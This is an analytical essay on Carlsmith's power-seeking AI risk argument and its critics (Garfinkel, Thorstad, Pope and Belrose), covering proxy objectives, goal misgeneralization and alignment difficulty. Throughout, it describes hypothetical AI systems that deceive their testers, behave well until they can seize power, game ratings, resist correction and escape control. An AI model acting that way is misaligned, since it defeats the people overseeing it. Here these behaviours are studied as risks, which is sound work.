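Carlsmith adds a qualification that makes the hypothesis harder to test. The hypothesis is supposed to let us predict that a system will seek power in a given situation if it would be planning for a problematic objective there, power would help, and its model lets it recognise this. Carlsmith says he tried to build something like the validity of these predictions into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness. To the extent that he succeeded, the link from goals to power-seeking is again partly a matter of definition, and the empirical question is whether people will build planners in this strong sense. He warns that one could use a weak notion of planning at one point in the argument and a strong one at another without noticing, and he considers this part of the case one of the places where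 his concepts are most likely to mislead.

### The electrical grid

Carlsmith uses an AI that runs an electrical grid to show that a system can be misaligned without seeking power. The AI's designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This misaligned behaviour could do a lot of harm. But the system isn't trying to hack into more computers to improve its calculations, or to stop engineers from taking it off the grid, so Carlsmith doesn't regard it as a threat to humanity's future.

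Carlsmith then imagines a version of the same AI that is an APS system. It plans strategically to send electricity only to town A, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. He accepts that such a system is possible in principle and that ordinary training might produce it. Developers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they observed, which could teach a system not to search for such plans, even if other misaligned behaviour survived. He thinks it would be great news for safety if such systems turned out to be easy to train.

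Carlsmith doubts that it would be easy, because the system plans for town A using a model of the world that includes what would happen if it gained more computing power or blocked the engineers. If these steps would help town A, its planning has to avoid them every time, even though it could recognise their value. Training would have to remove one kind of plan and leave the rest of the system's planning intact, which feels to him like "a delicate dance".

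The obvious counterexample is that most people rarely consider murder when they make plans. Carlsmith replies that murder seldom serves their objectives, because they object to it in itself and because it would cause them many other problems. He expects that people would consider murder much more often if it regularly served their objectives, as with sociopaths in very violent and lawless surroundings.

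He also describes a planner that considers seeking power but gives such plans a very low score. He thinks how easy it is to build this planner is closely related to how easy it is to give systems good objectives in general. So the doubt about the grid planner is largely a doubt about training. He supports that doubt here with an intuition about planning, but says that selecting for this kind of planner may turn out to be easy.

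### Where the assumption's two contributions went

Arguments that assume utility maximization use it to link an AI's goals to power-seeking, and small errors in those goals to catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument makes both links without that assumption, but in separate steps.

The instrumental convergence hypothesis now connects goals to power. It is not one of the six numbered premises, but it supports two of them. It supports premise 3 because, if most flawed objectives give a strategically aware planner a reason to seek power, developers can avoid power-seeking only by getting the objectives nearly right or blocking it some other way. It supports premise 4 because it gives a reason to expect the flawed systems people deploy to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also finds that leading arguments for both premises appeal to instrumental convergence.

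The difficulty premise takes the assumption's place in most of the second connection. An omission like the missing item among the twenty need not be fatal here, since Carlsmith doesn't think a system has to share its designers' values completely. A house-cleaning robot doesn't need an opinion about its owner's politics, and a system can shut itself down or ask for guidance when it meets an input its designers did not plan for. A flaw matters for his argument if it leads to power-seeking on an input the system actually receives. According to premise 3, such flaws will be hard to avoid and the flawed systems will still look attractive. According to premises 4 and 5, the resulting harm will be large and will grow.

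The hypothesis is also too weak to establish premise 3. It concerns full PS-alignment, which a system lacks if it would seek power on even one physically possible input, however unlikely. Premise 3 concerns the inputs a system would receive in use. Carlsmith illustrates the difference in his reply to people who say that humans are not especially power-seeking. Most people, he observes, have no good reason to try to found a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Almost everyone would therefore seek power on some possible input, yet most people never try to take over anything. To get from the hypothesis to premise 3, one has to show that developers will struggle to control their systems' objectives, abilities or circumstances well enough to keep them away from such inputs.

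### Garfinkel's doubts and Carlsmith's replies

Open Philanthropy asked several people, including the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel, to review a draft of the report. Carlsmith replied to Garfinkel's answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel accepts what he calls the conceptual version of instrumental convergence, the claim that for the vast majority of possible objective functions, the best policy involves harmful ways of gaining power. But he does not see why Carlsmith's empirical version would be true.

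Garfinkel imagines an AI trained with human feedback not to hurt its overseers and not to use doors marked as fire exits. The trainers penalise anything that comes close to violence, so the system learns to rate violent actions very badly. But its training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building, it sometimes walks through a fire exit but still refuses to hurt anyone. Its behaviour is misaligned, but it does not seek power. Unlike the grid planner, it can consider violent plans, but it rates them badly.

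Carlsmith found the example useful. He replied that this system's flaw is a missing rule about doors, which does not obviously give a planner a reason to want power. He loosely distinguished objectives that aim at outcomes from objectives that restrict how the system may act. The first kind seems to him more closely connected to power-seeking, but his report deliberately covers both, and he agreed that it needed to be clearer on this point.

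Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can either leave its engine off or start it and then change speed several times. If the car could choose among three speed changes at each of three later steps, there would be 27 trajectories with the engine on and one with it off. By the option-counting calculation, 27 out of 28 randomly drawn utility functions would then favour starting the engine. With ten choices per step, 1,000 out of 1,001 would. Garfinkel points out that if people gave the car negative feedback whenever it started its engine, it would soon learn to leave the engine off, and that finer speed control would not make this harder to teach. The share of possible goals that favour an action can thus rise without changing how hard it is to train the action away. Garfinkel notes that this is the simplest case he can think of and that the car does not plan, so a complex planner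 might behave differently.

Garfinkel is also wary of describing AI systems in terms of their objectives, because the word suggests an agent that pursues something single-mindedly. A human couch potato plans and understands the world well enough to count as strategically aware, but mostly stays home and plays video games. If we think of this person as a set of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, their calm behaviour seems to require a balance as hard to achieve as keeping an object still with thousands of rockets strapped to it. Garfinkel doubts that couch potatoes depend on any such balance. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the systems he worries about would also outperform humans at things like science, hacking and persuasion. But he conceded that people who are very good at science can be couch potatoes in many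 respects, so one can imagine raising a system's scientific ability without much changing its desire for power.

Garfinkel suggested skipping the question of whether a system is misaligned in some way and asking directly how likely it is to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith thought this might well be better. In the traditional argument, objectives that are not exactly right lead to power-seeking, and getting them exactly right is hard. He allowed that this may be "unnecessarily circuitous" if developers can concentrate on removing power-seeking itself, and he counted that possibility among his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system trained not to kill might find a close substitute that nobody had penalised, such as freezing people cryonically. Developers would also want their systems to seek power in some harmless ways, such as learning useful information,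 so they could not just train them to avoid everything that resembles power-seeking.

After this exchange, the hypothesis adds less to the argument. If developers can train against power-seeking directly, flawed objectives in other areas need not lead to it, and premise 3 depends on how well that training works.

### Thorstad's stronger thesis

Thorstad's objection concerns how much power an AI would pursue. He draws the same distinction as Gallow, and adds that even the claim that agents will pursue power is too weak to support the argument about existential risk. That argument depends on the stronger claim that many agents will pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

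Thorstad says that he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people want total and permanent control over humanity, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would not lead to catastrophe. Thorstad suggests that misalignment would be severe enough for catastrophe if an AI cared far too little about some forms of human disempowerment, or if it valued another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disempowerment. He argues that the usual evidence for misalignment does not show that deployed systems will be this misaligned.

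Carlsmith's six premises answer part of this objection. His hypothesis does not cover catastrophe, and he says that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful. He considers how much damage it would do and whether it would spread separately, in premises 4 and 5, so no single claim has to support the whole conclusion. He also says that ethical constraints are one reason people do not seek more power, which agrees with Thorstad's explanation of why he would not rob a bank. They disagree about whether AI systems will have such constraints. Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophe have not shown that AI systems will lack them, whereas Carlsmith thinks it could well be hard to give systems these constraints reliably, especially if developers cannot directly control which goals a system learns.

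### Did the argument change?

Carlsmith notes that Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo had all suggested by 2019 that arguments for existential risk from misaligned AI had shifted over time, although Ngo's views later changed. Carlsmith sees some of this in places, but he thinks the "basic thrust" has stayed much the same for him and others he knows: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have default incentives to disempower humans.

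Much of this disagreement is about speed. If AI went from weak to overwhelmingly capable in one jump, people might never see a weaker system try to deceive them and fail, and the first powerful system might have no rivals. Gradual progress would give people more chances to notice and correct misalignment, so anyone who expects it and still argues for AI risk has to explain why those chances would not be enough. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel discusses Bostrom's argument and what smoother progress would imply. Carlsmith does not think the basic argument requires a sudden jump.

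He is right that the conclusion and the general story have survived, but the support for them has changed considerably, which matters for how much to believe them. An objection to the maximizer assumption, or a counterexample to a theorem about random utility functions, weakens the older argument more than Carlsmith's. Evidence that developers can easily train capable planners not to seek power would severely weaken Carlsmith's argument, but a supporter of the older argument could reply that sufficiently capable systems will become maximizers anyway.

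### Other versions without a utility function

Carlsmith says his analysis is probably closest to Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Ngo argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will be misaligned with ours, and that they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree that depends on several traits, including planning, coherence and the scale of the outcomes an agent cares about. Ngo makes large-scale goals an explicit premise, whereas Carlsmith's definition of an APS system allows for modest and short-term ones. Ngo's agents have a more obvious reason to seek power, but he has to show that training will produce agents with such goals.

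In *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith later divided the problem differently, asking what would have to be true of an AI for it to turn against people. It would have to plan capably and act on its plans, care about outcomes in the world beyond the immediate future, and be in a situation where seeking power looks better to it than the alternatives. The last condition depends heavily on how easily the AI could succeed. If it could take over with little effort and by many routes, even a weak interest in what power would bring might be enough, so small flaws in its objectives could be fatal even though it maximizes nothing. If an attempt would probably fail, the AI would also have to consider what it would lose by getting caught and what it could gain by cooperating, and we cannot tell which option it would prefer from a general argument that power is useful.

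## Why would aligned systems be harder to build than misaligned ones?

Carlsmith's difficulty premise is that aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". This is a comparison, so it differs from the claim that alignment is hard. He gave the premise a probability of 40 per cent, assuming that APS systems become feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them.

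### Harder than what?

Suppose we measure difficulty in researcher-years, and the easiest aligned APS system to build takes 1,000 of them. If the easiest misaligned system that anyone would want to deploy takes 950, alignment is a very hard problem, but the premise is false because a developer with enough researchers to build the misaligned system has nearly enough to build the aligned one. If the aligned system instead takes 10 researcher-years and the misaligned one takes 1, twenty people could build the aligned system in six months, so alignment is easy. The premise is still true in that case if "much harder" refers to the ratio, because the aligned system takes ten times as much work.

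The gap between the figures is one form of the alignment tax, the extra resources needed or capability lost in building an aligned version of a system. In this example the tax is 50 researcher-years where the premise is false and 9 where it is true. Carlsmith's wording leaves open whether the ratio or the tax matters, but his argument works only if developers would be tempted to avoid the tax, as they might be if the figures were 1,000 and 100.

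The condition that the misaligned system look attractive also matters, because it excludes the easiest systems to build from the comparison. A planner that openly robs its owner may be simple to build, but nobody would deploy it. Carlsmith accepts that such failures would limit sales. If developers couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he would expect few profitable robots rather than many robots that kill cats. Visible misbehaviour in crude systems is therefore weak evidence for the premise. Supporting it requires a reason to expect systems that behave well enough to sell and seek power later.

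### Full and practical alignment

The premise concerns practical PS-alignment, which is much weaker than full PS-alignment because the full kind has to hold on every physically possible input. Carlsmith's example of such an input is a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. But an input has to reach the system through the channels its designers intended, so rewriting the system's internal settings does not count. Similarly, he notes, a soldier can be loyal even if arbitrary brain surgery could change that.

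Practical PS-alignment depends on where people deploy the system. The same system might be practically PS-aligned in a locked warehouse but not on the open internet. Developers can therefore give the system objectives that do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs X, and they can keep it from receiving inputs outside X. The larger X is, the less they depend on controlling the inputs.

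Even the practical standard is demanding, since a single failure violates it. Suppose a system would seek power on one input in a million, at random. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million inputs without doing so, and a test on a thousand inputs would miss the problem 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Function plus safety

Carlsmith's most general reason for expecting aligned systems to be harder to build is that safety is an extra requirement. It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions, and easier to set off a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. The extra requirement makes an aligned system at least as hard to build as the easiest system with the same abilities, but not necessarily *much* harder.

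Ben Garfinkel, in his review for Open Philanthropy, agrees in principle but says that some failures are much less natural than others. Anyone could make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to an explosion, so making safe ones takes no extra effort. He thinks it is an open question whether a useful AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like a plane that is very unlikely to crash or more like trousers that are very unlikely to explode. Carlsmith replied that many people regard power-seeking as a natural failure for strategically aware planners, and that if this is wrong, "things are really looking up". The general argument thus depends on the instrumental convergence hypothesis.

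The philosopher David Wallace, another of the reviewers, suspects that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with understanding how to build APS systems at all. He is also sceptical that people will teach such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the two figures in the example rise and fall together, because anyone who can build the attractive misaligned system already knows most of what the aligned one requires.

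The natural reply to Wallace is based on how people build AI now. Machine learning developers choose a system's general design, size, training process and scoring criteria, and often get a system that can do a task in ways they don't understand. Wallace's view would still hold if these methods never produced APS systems, but it becomes harder to defend as developers make more progress with them.

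### Proxy objectives

Developers usually control what a system pursues through a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that can differ from what they want. Carlsmith's examples include hand-written objectives, simple metrics such as clicks and profits, automatic training signals, human ratings and English sentences. Each gives some information about the intended behaviour but may omit something that matters for an input nobody anticipated.

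Human institutions also run into this problem. A railway that pays its builders by the mile gives them a reason to lay unnecessary track. AI systems have done similar things. One that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on a grasping task using human ratings, learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the rater as if it was grasping the object.

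Carlsmith grants that such mistakes are generally easy to fix in weak systems that face a limited range of inputs, but he expects the problem to grow with capability. Advanced AI is useful partly because it finds solutions people would not think of, and people cannot check in advance whether those solutions will satisfy the proxy in the way they meant. Suppose one plan in a hundred would fool a human rater into scoring it above every honest plan. A system that compares ten plans has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, while a system that compares a thousand will almost always find one, and will choose it if it is aiming for high ratings.

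Carlsmith thinks human feedback may turn out to be enough for alignment, but developers would have to make it work without unrealistic amounts of supervision, capture people's preferences about behaviour they can't directly understand, and remove any incentive to mislead the raters. The method must also stay competitive as systems become more capable, or developers who use it will fall behind.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins the case for concern with the difficulty of specifying precisely what we want, illustrated by King Midas. An AI that understands what people mean by their instructions would go a long way towards solving that problem. It would not solve the one Carlsmith raises. He expects capable systems to understand human wishes, but doubts that developers will know how to make systems pursue those wishes for their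 own sake. He imagines training agents to obtain bananas in a complicated environment where they have to model people. The agents might learn exactly what we mean by aligned behaviour, and provide it whenever we gave them bananas for it, while still caring only about bananas.

Garfinkel does not believe that bad ratings could produce an AI bent on conquest. Many intermediate behaviours lie between a harmless personal assistant and a successful conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest and minor acts of violence or manipulation. Raters would have to approve of increasingly terrible conduct over a long period for feedback to turn one into the other. He finds it a stretch to extrapolate from a robot hand that briefly fooled someone to an AI that seeks conquest.

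Carlsmith answered that he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning, and so strengthening that reasoning. For example, a system might behave well now to gain power later. He added that a system could learn to plan by trial and error, and then plan something that nobody had rewarded.

Garfinkel had some sympathy with the point about planning. Someone who had to learn world conquest by trial and error would fail publicly many times and be stopped, but someone who could rehearse it mentally would reveal much less. Similarly, if an AI tries out its ideas in an internal simulation that its developers can't read, they might miss the alarming intermediate steps. But Garfinkel was unsure whether such a process would favour those steps, and wanted to see much more analysis before giving this possibility a lot of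 weight.

### Selecting behaviour without fixing motives

Even a perfect measure of the intended behaviour might not yield a system that pursues that behaviour. Machine learning mostly works by search. A procedure called gradient descent changes a neural network's many adjustable values, called weights, in small steps that improve the network's score. Developers choose the score, but the network ends up with whatever objectives the search happens to produce.

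Carlsmith takes an example from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system could learn to look for the exit or to look for the green arrow. Both objectives earn a perfect score on these mazes, so the score can't be used to distinguish them, however long the training lasts. In a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else, a system that learned to look for the arrow goes there instead of to the exit. This happens even though the developers scored the system on exactly what they wanted, which was reaching the exit. They could have avoided the problem by moving the arrow in a few of the training mazes, but only if they had foreseen it.

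Human evolution may be a natural case of the same thing. It selected for passing on genes, but produced people who want sex, status and safety, and who use contraception. In a simulation by computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman, trees sheltered agents from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that after reproductive age they would starve rather than leave them.

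Carlsmith gives several reasons why a search might settle on the wrong objective. A proxy may be simpler to learn than the real aim, as bodily harm is a simpler idea than genetic fitness. It may also give quicker feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs a long sequence of correct moves to leave a level, so that aim is too difficult to train on directly, and rewarding the program for something like curiosity helps. The most worrying reason is that many objectives would lead a strategically aware system to behave well in training, because good results lead to deployment and so to more influence, whereas few objectives include behaving well for its own sake.

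This last reason is a counting argument with the same gap as the older argument's count of end states, since it needs an assumption about how likely training is to produce each objective. Carlsmith allows that the assumption could go the other way, because the systems that perform best, once sophisticated enough to understand the scoring criteria, might be those that care about the criteria themselves. Developers can also search for inputs that expose a bad objective, and may learn to read objectives from a network's internal states. Carlsmith calls how often such problems arise "an open empirical question".

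If training does often produce the wrong objective, though, this argument supports the difficulty premise more directly than the others do. A system that looks for arrows performs as well as one that looks for exits as long as people observe it only in mazes with arrows at the exit. Selecting for good performance can therefore produce either system, and getting the right motive takes additional work.

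Garfinkel finds the analogy with evolution less worrying than Carlsmith does. Killing and coercion often helped our ancestors reproduce. He recalls high estimates of violent death which imply that people who passed on their genes committed about 0.25 murders each on average. No AI developer would reward opportunistic murder, and developers could regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. Evolution's feedback was mixed, because aggression sometimes led to retaliation or exile, yet most people came to find many violent ways of getting what they want nearly unthinkable. Garfinkel expects consistent feedback to produce a stronger and more reliable aversion. Carlsmith agreed that this might work if the aversion is deep enough to last as the system becomes more capable.

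Garfinkel also questions how far a system would stray in a situation it had not met in training. He accepts that systems will make small mistakes, such as walking through a fire exit in a new building. But he argues that a system consistently penalised for anything coercive would have to generalise extremely badly to end up conquering the world. Very few possible behaviours amount to successful conquest, so random error in training is unlikely to produce one. Something would have to push the system strongly towards conquest, and he sees no obvious reason to expect that.

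Carlsmith responded that the answer depends on how we think about the system. If we think of it as a pattern of behaviour, training seems able to move it in any direction, and conquest is one strange pattern among many. If the system instead has objectives and plans for achieving them, power would help it achieve many of the objectives that would explain its good behaviour so far. He gave the example of a science AI that acquires the objective of learning as much science as it can, sees that people would stop it if it harmed anyone now, and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. He conceded that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel much better if he knew that such deceptively good behaviour would never occur.

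Generalization can go wrong for ordinary reasons. An AI that has learned "coercion" or "consent" from everyday examples will have to apply these concepts to strange cases that nobody has rated, and people also disagree about how to apply them there. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, suggests that philosophy could help, since philosophers analyse human concepts partly to work out how they apply to unusual cases.

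### Does training give fine control?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in "AI is easy to control" (2023) that developers have considerable control over what goes on inside their systems, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Unlike parents and teachers, who can only influence a child from outside, AI developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, choose its training data and rewards, and run the same experiment thousands of times with one detail altered. Belrose has said that even if developers could only vary a system's written instructions, they would be better placed to influence it than people are to influence each other, because they could run many controlled experiments. On this view, a hidden plan to seize power would have trouble surviving training, because gradient descent adjusts the whole network towards better performance and would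 tend to wear away a plan that contributes nothing to it.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Steven Byrnes welcomed their essay but was much more pessimistic. He pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts in the meantime need not overwrite it. So the argument that learning wears away hidden motives doesn't seem to hold for brains, and it may not hold for an AI that learns more as a brain does. Belrose denied that their case depends on future AI resembling today's language models. She thinks it holds in a very wide range of scenarios, as long as developers can adjust a system's internals directly instead of relying on external rewards and punishments.

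Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that a huge gap separates having a network's weights from understanding what they do. He sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but the slow pace of research into understanding them as a reason to doubt it. He thinks researchers will probably work out what is going on inside AIs eventually, but may not do so in time.

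Gradient descent changes weights only where a change would improve the score. In the maze example, the system that looks for exits and the one that looks for arrows both score perfectly, so it corrects neither. Direct access to the weights therefore gives developers very fine control over how a system performs on the training data, but the score alone gives them no control over differences that don't show up in that data. This limits what Pope and Belrose can conclude, but it doesn't make the wrong objective more likely than the right one. Some critics of their essay accept most of the advantages it lists and agree that evolution is a misleading guide to training by gradient descent. Experiments on trained models bear more directly on this dispute than either side's analogies.

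The difficulty premise compares aligned AIs with attractive misaligned ones, so comparing AIs with humans doesn't address it. AIs could be much easier to control than people, and aligned AIs could still be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. People are safe partly because no individual can outplan everyone else, and an APS system might not have that limitation.

### Smaller goals, narrower skills, tighter circumstances

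Practical PS-alignment does not require perfect objectives, so developers could settle for goals that give a system less reason to seek power, such as short-term ones. A system that cares only about the next hour gains little from a scheme that pays off in ten years, and it has less reason to deceive anyone to get deployed. Carlsmith thinks this might well help, but people have long-term projects, such as running companies and managing scientific experiments, and competition will push them to automate these more fully. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce long-term goals even if nobody wants them, and a very capable system may need only an hour to gain power.

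Another option is to build AIs with narrow abilities. An AI that is excellent at one kind of research but very bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. Specialisation is common in human economies and often produces better tools. The best cameras and torches, for example, are not the ones in phones. But people carry phones because one device is convenient, and they value general assistants and executives for similar reasons. A company that redesigns its factory would rather reuse its robots than buy new ones. Some narrow skills are also dangerous on their own. A system that can do little except break into computers and copy itself could spread very widely.

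Developers would also have to keep a limited system from gaining dangerous new abilities. If it learns while it works, it may pick up skills that make new kinds of power-seeking possible, just as learning to hack into bank accounts gives a person new options. Even if developers prevent this, others will have strong incentives to build more capable systems, and a method that works only below some level of ability will become obsolete. Carlsmith thinks developers could get around this by using the limited systems they trust to help find methods for stronger ones. But he warns that those systems might not find an adequate plan either, and that developers might then build still stronger systems to ask for one, until they reached the limit of what they could control.

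Finally, people can change an AI's circumstances. They can remove options, for example by keeping a computer off the internet, or change incentives so that the system expects to lose more than it gains by misbehaving. Human society depends on such arrangements. In Carlsmith's example, a contractor called Bob wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing, so he doesn't need to share his employer's goals. But if Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone noticing, and if he were better at escaping detection, the law would discourage him less. The controls therefore have to improve as AI systems do, although trusted AIs could do some of the guarding.

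A deployed system will also face different circumstances from those in which its developers saw it behave well, because the world changes, partly through the system's own actions. Deployment gives the system more influence than it had in testing, and a sophisticated system might recognise the difference.

### Poor understanding, tests and the cost of errors

Engineers make bridges and aircraft reliable partly by designing them piece by piece on physical principles they understand. Developers who find a network by search have no such principles to rely on, so they have to experiment on it to learn what it knows and how it is likely to behave. Carlsmith notes that researchers are working on understanding networks, but that nobody needs their results to train a larger network or, probably, to sell one. This lack of understanding therefore makes an aligned system harder to build without doing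 the same for an attractive misaligned one. He adds that knowing the mechanism might not be enough, because an agent much better at planning than the people studying it could still be hard to predict.

Garfinkel points out that this difficulty may take a different form if the systems that automate engineering or business are large networks of separate models. Understanding them might then be more like understanding a big institution. He is generally more optimistic about cases in which power-seeking would have to emerge from many parts interacting, since keeping humans involved at certain points could help more. Carlsmith agrees that those cases look more hopeful, but says developers could face both difficulties at once.

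Testing is a further problem, because developers select the systems that pass. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast a population of simulated organisms could replicate, so he paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to detect, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Selection against failing the test was enough to produce this behaviour without any plan to deceive.

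Something similar can happen when developers use test results to guide training. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discusses Anthropic's report on testing its Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model and used the results to steer training towards a pass, apparently with the implicit rule that training would continue until enough of the tests came out well. Under that rule, any released model will mostly pass, so nostalgebraist doubts that the procedure would stop the release of a model with the faults the tests are meant to detect.

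A strategically aware but misaligned system might deliberately mislead its testers if being deployed would better serve its objectives. Aircraft and nuclear plants can be dangerous, but they don't try to look safer than they are. Carlsmith thinks the closest comparison may be computer security, where engineers plan against an intelligent opponent. If the system is better at deception than its testers are at detecting it, they learn little from a good test result. This again makes only aligned systems harder to build, because a misaligned system that deceives its testers is as attractive to deploy as a safe one until something goes wrong.

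Most technologies became safe because people learned from accidents, and Carlsmith doubts that developers could rely on this with AI. The harm from a plane crash is limited, but an escaped virus gets harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks a capable power-seeking system would be more like the virus, particularly if it could copy itself. A lab storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would need to be able to survive a nuclear attack, a standard that bridges don't have to meet. He finds the record of high-security laboratories, nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons facilities "very far from comforting". The argument is strongest if the first serious failure involves a system that people can't stop. If weaker systems fail first, and visibly, developers could still learn by trial and error.

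Carlsmith's best guess is that full PS-alignment will be very difficult, especially if developers find systems by search and do not understand them deeply. He is less sure about practical PS-alignment, because it depends on how a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances combine. He thinks several of the partial measures may be useful, and that even those that fail at high levels of capability might help researchers find better ones. Garfinkel considered the same arguments, gave the premise a probability of 15 per cent, and named it as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith.

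## Do the arguments for difficulty still depend on maximization?

Carlsmith gives four reasons to expect alignment to be hard, all of which also worried people who assumed a maximizer: proxies diverge from what people want, selection can produce goals nobody intended, systems can deceive their testers, and some errors can't be undone. An APS planner may be much milder than a maximizer. It may stop when a result is good enough, pursue several objectives at once, or never consider certain plans. If any of the four reasons applies only to an agent that pushes its objective to the limit, the difficulty premise still partly depends on maximization.

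### Proxies under strong optimization

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the argument about proxies. It models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world has several attributes, and the person prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes. The paper also assumes "complete optimization", meaning that, given unlimited time, the robot raises the proxy to the highest value that resources allow, or without bound if there is no highest value.

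Two conditions make this disastrous. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for the person, as can happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If it can fall low enough, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that leave the person at that level. From there, the robot can raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, so a robot that optimizes completely has to go past this state.

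The harm from a proxy that omits something people value can depend heavily on whether the AI optimizes it completely. Suppose people have ten hours to divide between A and B, and value the result at √A + √B. The best division is five hours each, which gives a value of 4.47. The AI's proxy is √A, which omits B. A full maximizer puts all ten hours into A, which gives people 3.16, a loss of 29 per cent. A limited optimizer that stops at six hours, leaving four for B, reduces the value by only about half of one per cent. The last two columns of the table show the results if people instead value the product A × B, so that neither is worth anything without the other.

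| Hours on A | Proxy √A | √A + √B | Loss | A × B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| 6 | 2.45 | 4.45 | 0.5% | 24 | 4% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 11% | 9 | 64% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 29% | 0 | 100% |

If the AI starts with one hour on A, raising the proxy helps people until the AI spends five hours on A, then hurts them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but can put only two of these into the proxy. Total value rises at first and then falls, ending below its starting point for every possible pair.

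However, an AI that isn't a maximizer won't necessarily stop at six hours. One that aims for 95 per cent of the highest possible proxy score would put about nine hours into A, and people who need both things would lose nearly two thirds of the value. The damage depends on how far the system moves the world before it stops or is stopped. A developer who keeps asking for a higher score makes it move the world further, even if the system would have stopped at a lower score.

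Some small errors in a proxy are also dangerous without extreme optimization. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for reaching a state that is valuable only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 but takes 100 steps to reach each time, an average of 1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step for staying at the intermediate state, a policy that maximizes average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the goal. A much cruder planner would probably make the same choice, since 5 is well above 1. If the intermediate state is having money or influence, the system accumulates power for its own sake.

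Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains in a suitable proxy would be real gains. People can also update the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, they would tell the robot to work on B once it had worked enough on A. Updating reliably helps if the robot wastes nothing, works slowly relative to how fast people react, and doesn't hinder them from changing its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risk.

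The argument from proxies therefore still holds in a weaker form. Incomplete proxies can do serious harm without a maximizer, but the proof that they end in disaster applies only to a robot that optimizes completely and that nobody corrects. Developers of a milder planner have an easier task as long as they can keep correcting it, which depends on whether it resists correction. The theorem doesn't cover resistance, because the robot in the model never tries to stop people from changing its proxy.

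### Yudkowsky and Soares on how hard AIs will push

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that highly capable AIs will not be mild. Their central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted only that this would most likely happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think the outcome is easy to predict, even though the path to it is hard to foresee, because loss of control is the default.

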